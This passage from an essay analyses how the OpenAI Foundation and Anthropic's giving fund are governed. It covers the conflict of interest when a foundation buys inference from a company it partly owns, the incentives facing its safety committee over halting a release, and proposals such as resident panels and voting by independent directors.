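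AI labour also removes a protection against foolish plans. A foundation with such a plan now has to find researchers and charities willing to carry it out, and some of them will refuse or persuade it to do something more sensible. Ten thousand AI agents will probably start work the same day without objecting. The larger the share of its budget a foundation spends on AI labour, the more it needs some other way for people to object before the work begins.

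Who to ask depends on the problem. Residents know which city services fail them, so the Foundation could let a randomly chosen panel of residents divide a city's grant between projects. Patients and their families could help rank diseases. In biological defence, a public debate about the worst gaps might help an attacker, so specialists, ideally from outside the Foundation, would have to make more of the decisions in private. If the Foundation let residents and patients allocate $100 million of its $1 billion a year, it would learn whether they chose worse than its own staff.

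Anthropic's fund gives outsiders even less of a formal role. It is a company wholly owned by Anthropic, not a charity, so it probably has no charitable purpose of its own for an attorney general to enforce. Anthropic says this form lets it switch between kinds of giving, and it has ruled out using the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political donations. Stokel-Walker reports that Anthropic's founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while an independent trust can appoint most of the directors. That trust is the closest the public has to a representative at Anthropic.

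### When a foundation owns part of its supplier

The OpenAI Foundation has a particular reason to choose badly, because most of its wealth is in a company whose models it might buy.

Suppose the Foundation paid OpenAI $100 million a year for inference. Investors value OpenAI at $852 billion, or about $17 for each dollar of its roughly $50 billion in annual revenue. At that ratio, an extra $100 million of annual revenue might add $1.7 billion to the company's value and about $360 million to the Foundation's 21% stake, more than the Foundation would spend in a year. Investors would probably value sales to OpenAI's own controlling shareholder at much less, but even a quarter of the $360 million gain would nearly cover the cost of the purchase.

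The Foundation may not have to pay. Under the agreement with the California Attorney General, the company must give the Foundation reasonable access to its models, research and staff "without compensation" when the mission requires it. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. These terms already provide part of the supply agreement that a foundation would want before crunch time. But they don't specify an amount, and nobody knows how the company would respond if the Foundation asked for a billion dollars' worth of inference when chips were scarce.

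Free inference would stop the Foundation enriching itself through its purchases, since OpenAI's other shareholders would bear about 79% of the cost. But it would also make OpenAI's models look cheaper than they are. In the earlier hospital example, a better model at $9 an attempt would still cost less overall than a free one, because engineers would waste less time on failed repairs. The Foundation should therefore have outsiders test several companies' models on the same tasks, without knowing which is which, and include the cost of checking in the comparison.

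The conflict is most serious when the safety committee considers stopping a release. If a halt caused OpenAI's shares to fall by 10%, the Foundation would lose $16.7 billion on its year-end holdings, about 400 times what it gave away in 2025. The Foundation's directors would have to accept that loss for the sake of the mission, and most of them also sit on the company's board.

The agreement contains several safeguards against this. The chair of the safety committee, Zico Kolter, can't be a director of the company. Within a year, the Foundation had to add one more director who serves only the Foundation. The company must have policies on conflicts of interest. Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on their duties, although the company's own chief compliance officer helps provide it. Members of one Foundation board committee must be available to meet California's attorney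 general twice a year.

Critics think this is far too little. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this overlap a "structural conflict of interest". The Foundation appointed its second separate director, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. The report card suggests the appointment was a publicity move, because it came soon after the Hugging Face breach. Whatever the motive, Christiano knows a great deal about how AI could go wrong, which makes the board better. But only two of its eleven members are free of the conflict, so the other nine can outvote them.

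The Foundation could adopt a stronger rule, similar to one OpenAI announced in 2019. *Not for Private Gain* describes that rule, which let only directors without a financial stake vote where investors' interests and the mission might conflict. Under the Foundation's version, only directors who are not on the company's board would decide on purchases from OpenAI, large sales of its shares, and grants to groups that test or criticise its models. The Foundation would need more than two such directors for this to work well, and it can appoint them without asking the company.

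The Foundation could also own less of OpenAI, because its special shares would keep it in control of the board. Bracy (2026), a critic of the restructuring, says in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that this should concern the regulator that protects investors, since other shareholders might end up in a company run by someone with no money in it. A smaller stake would be an advantage for the safety committee, however. If the Foundation sold half its stake and put the proceeds into unrelated assets, a halt that cut OpenAI's share price by 10% would cost it about $8.4 billion instead of $16.7 billion, and it would have the same power to order the halt.
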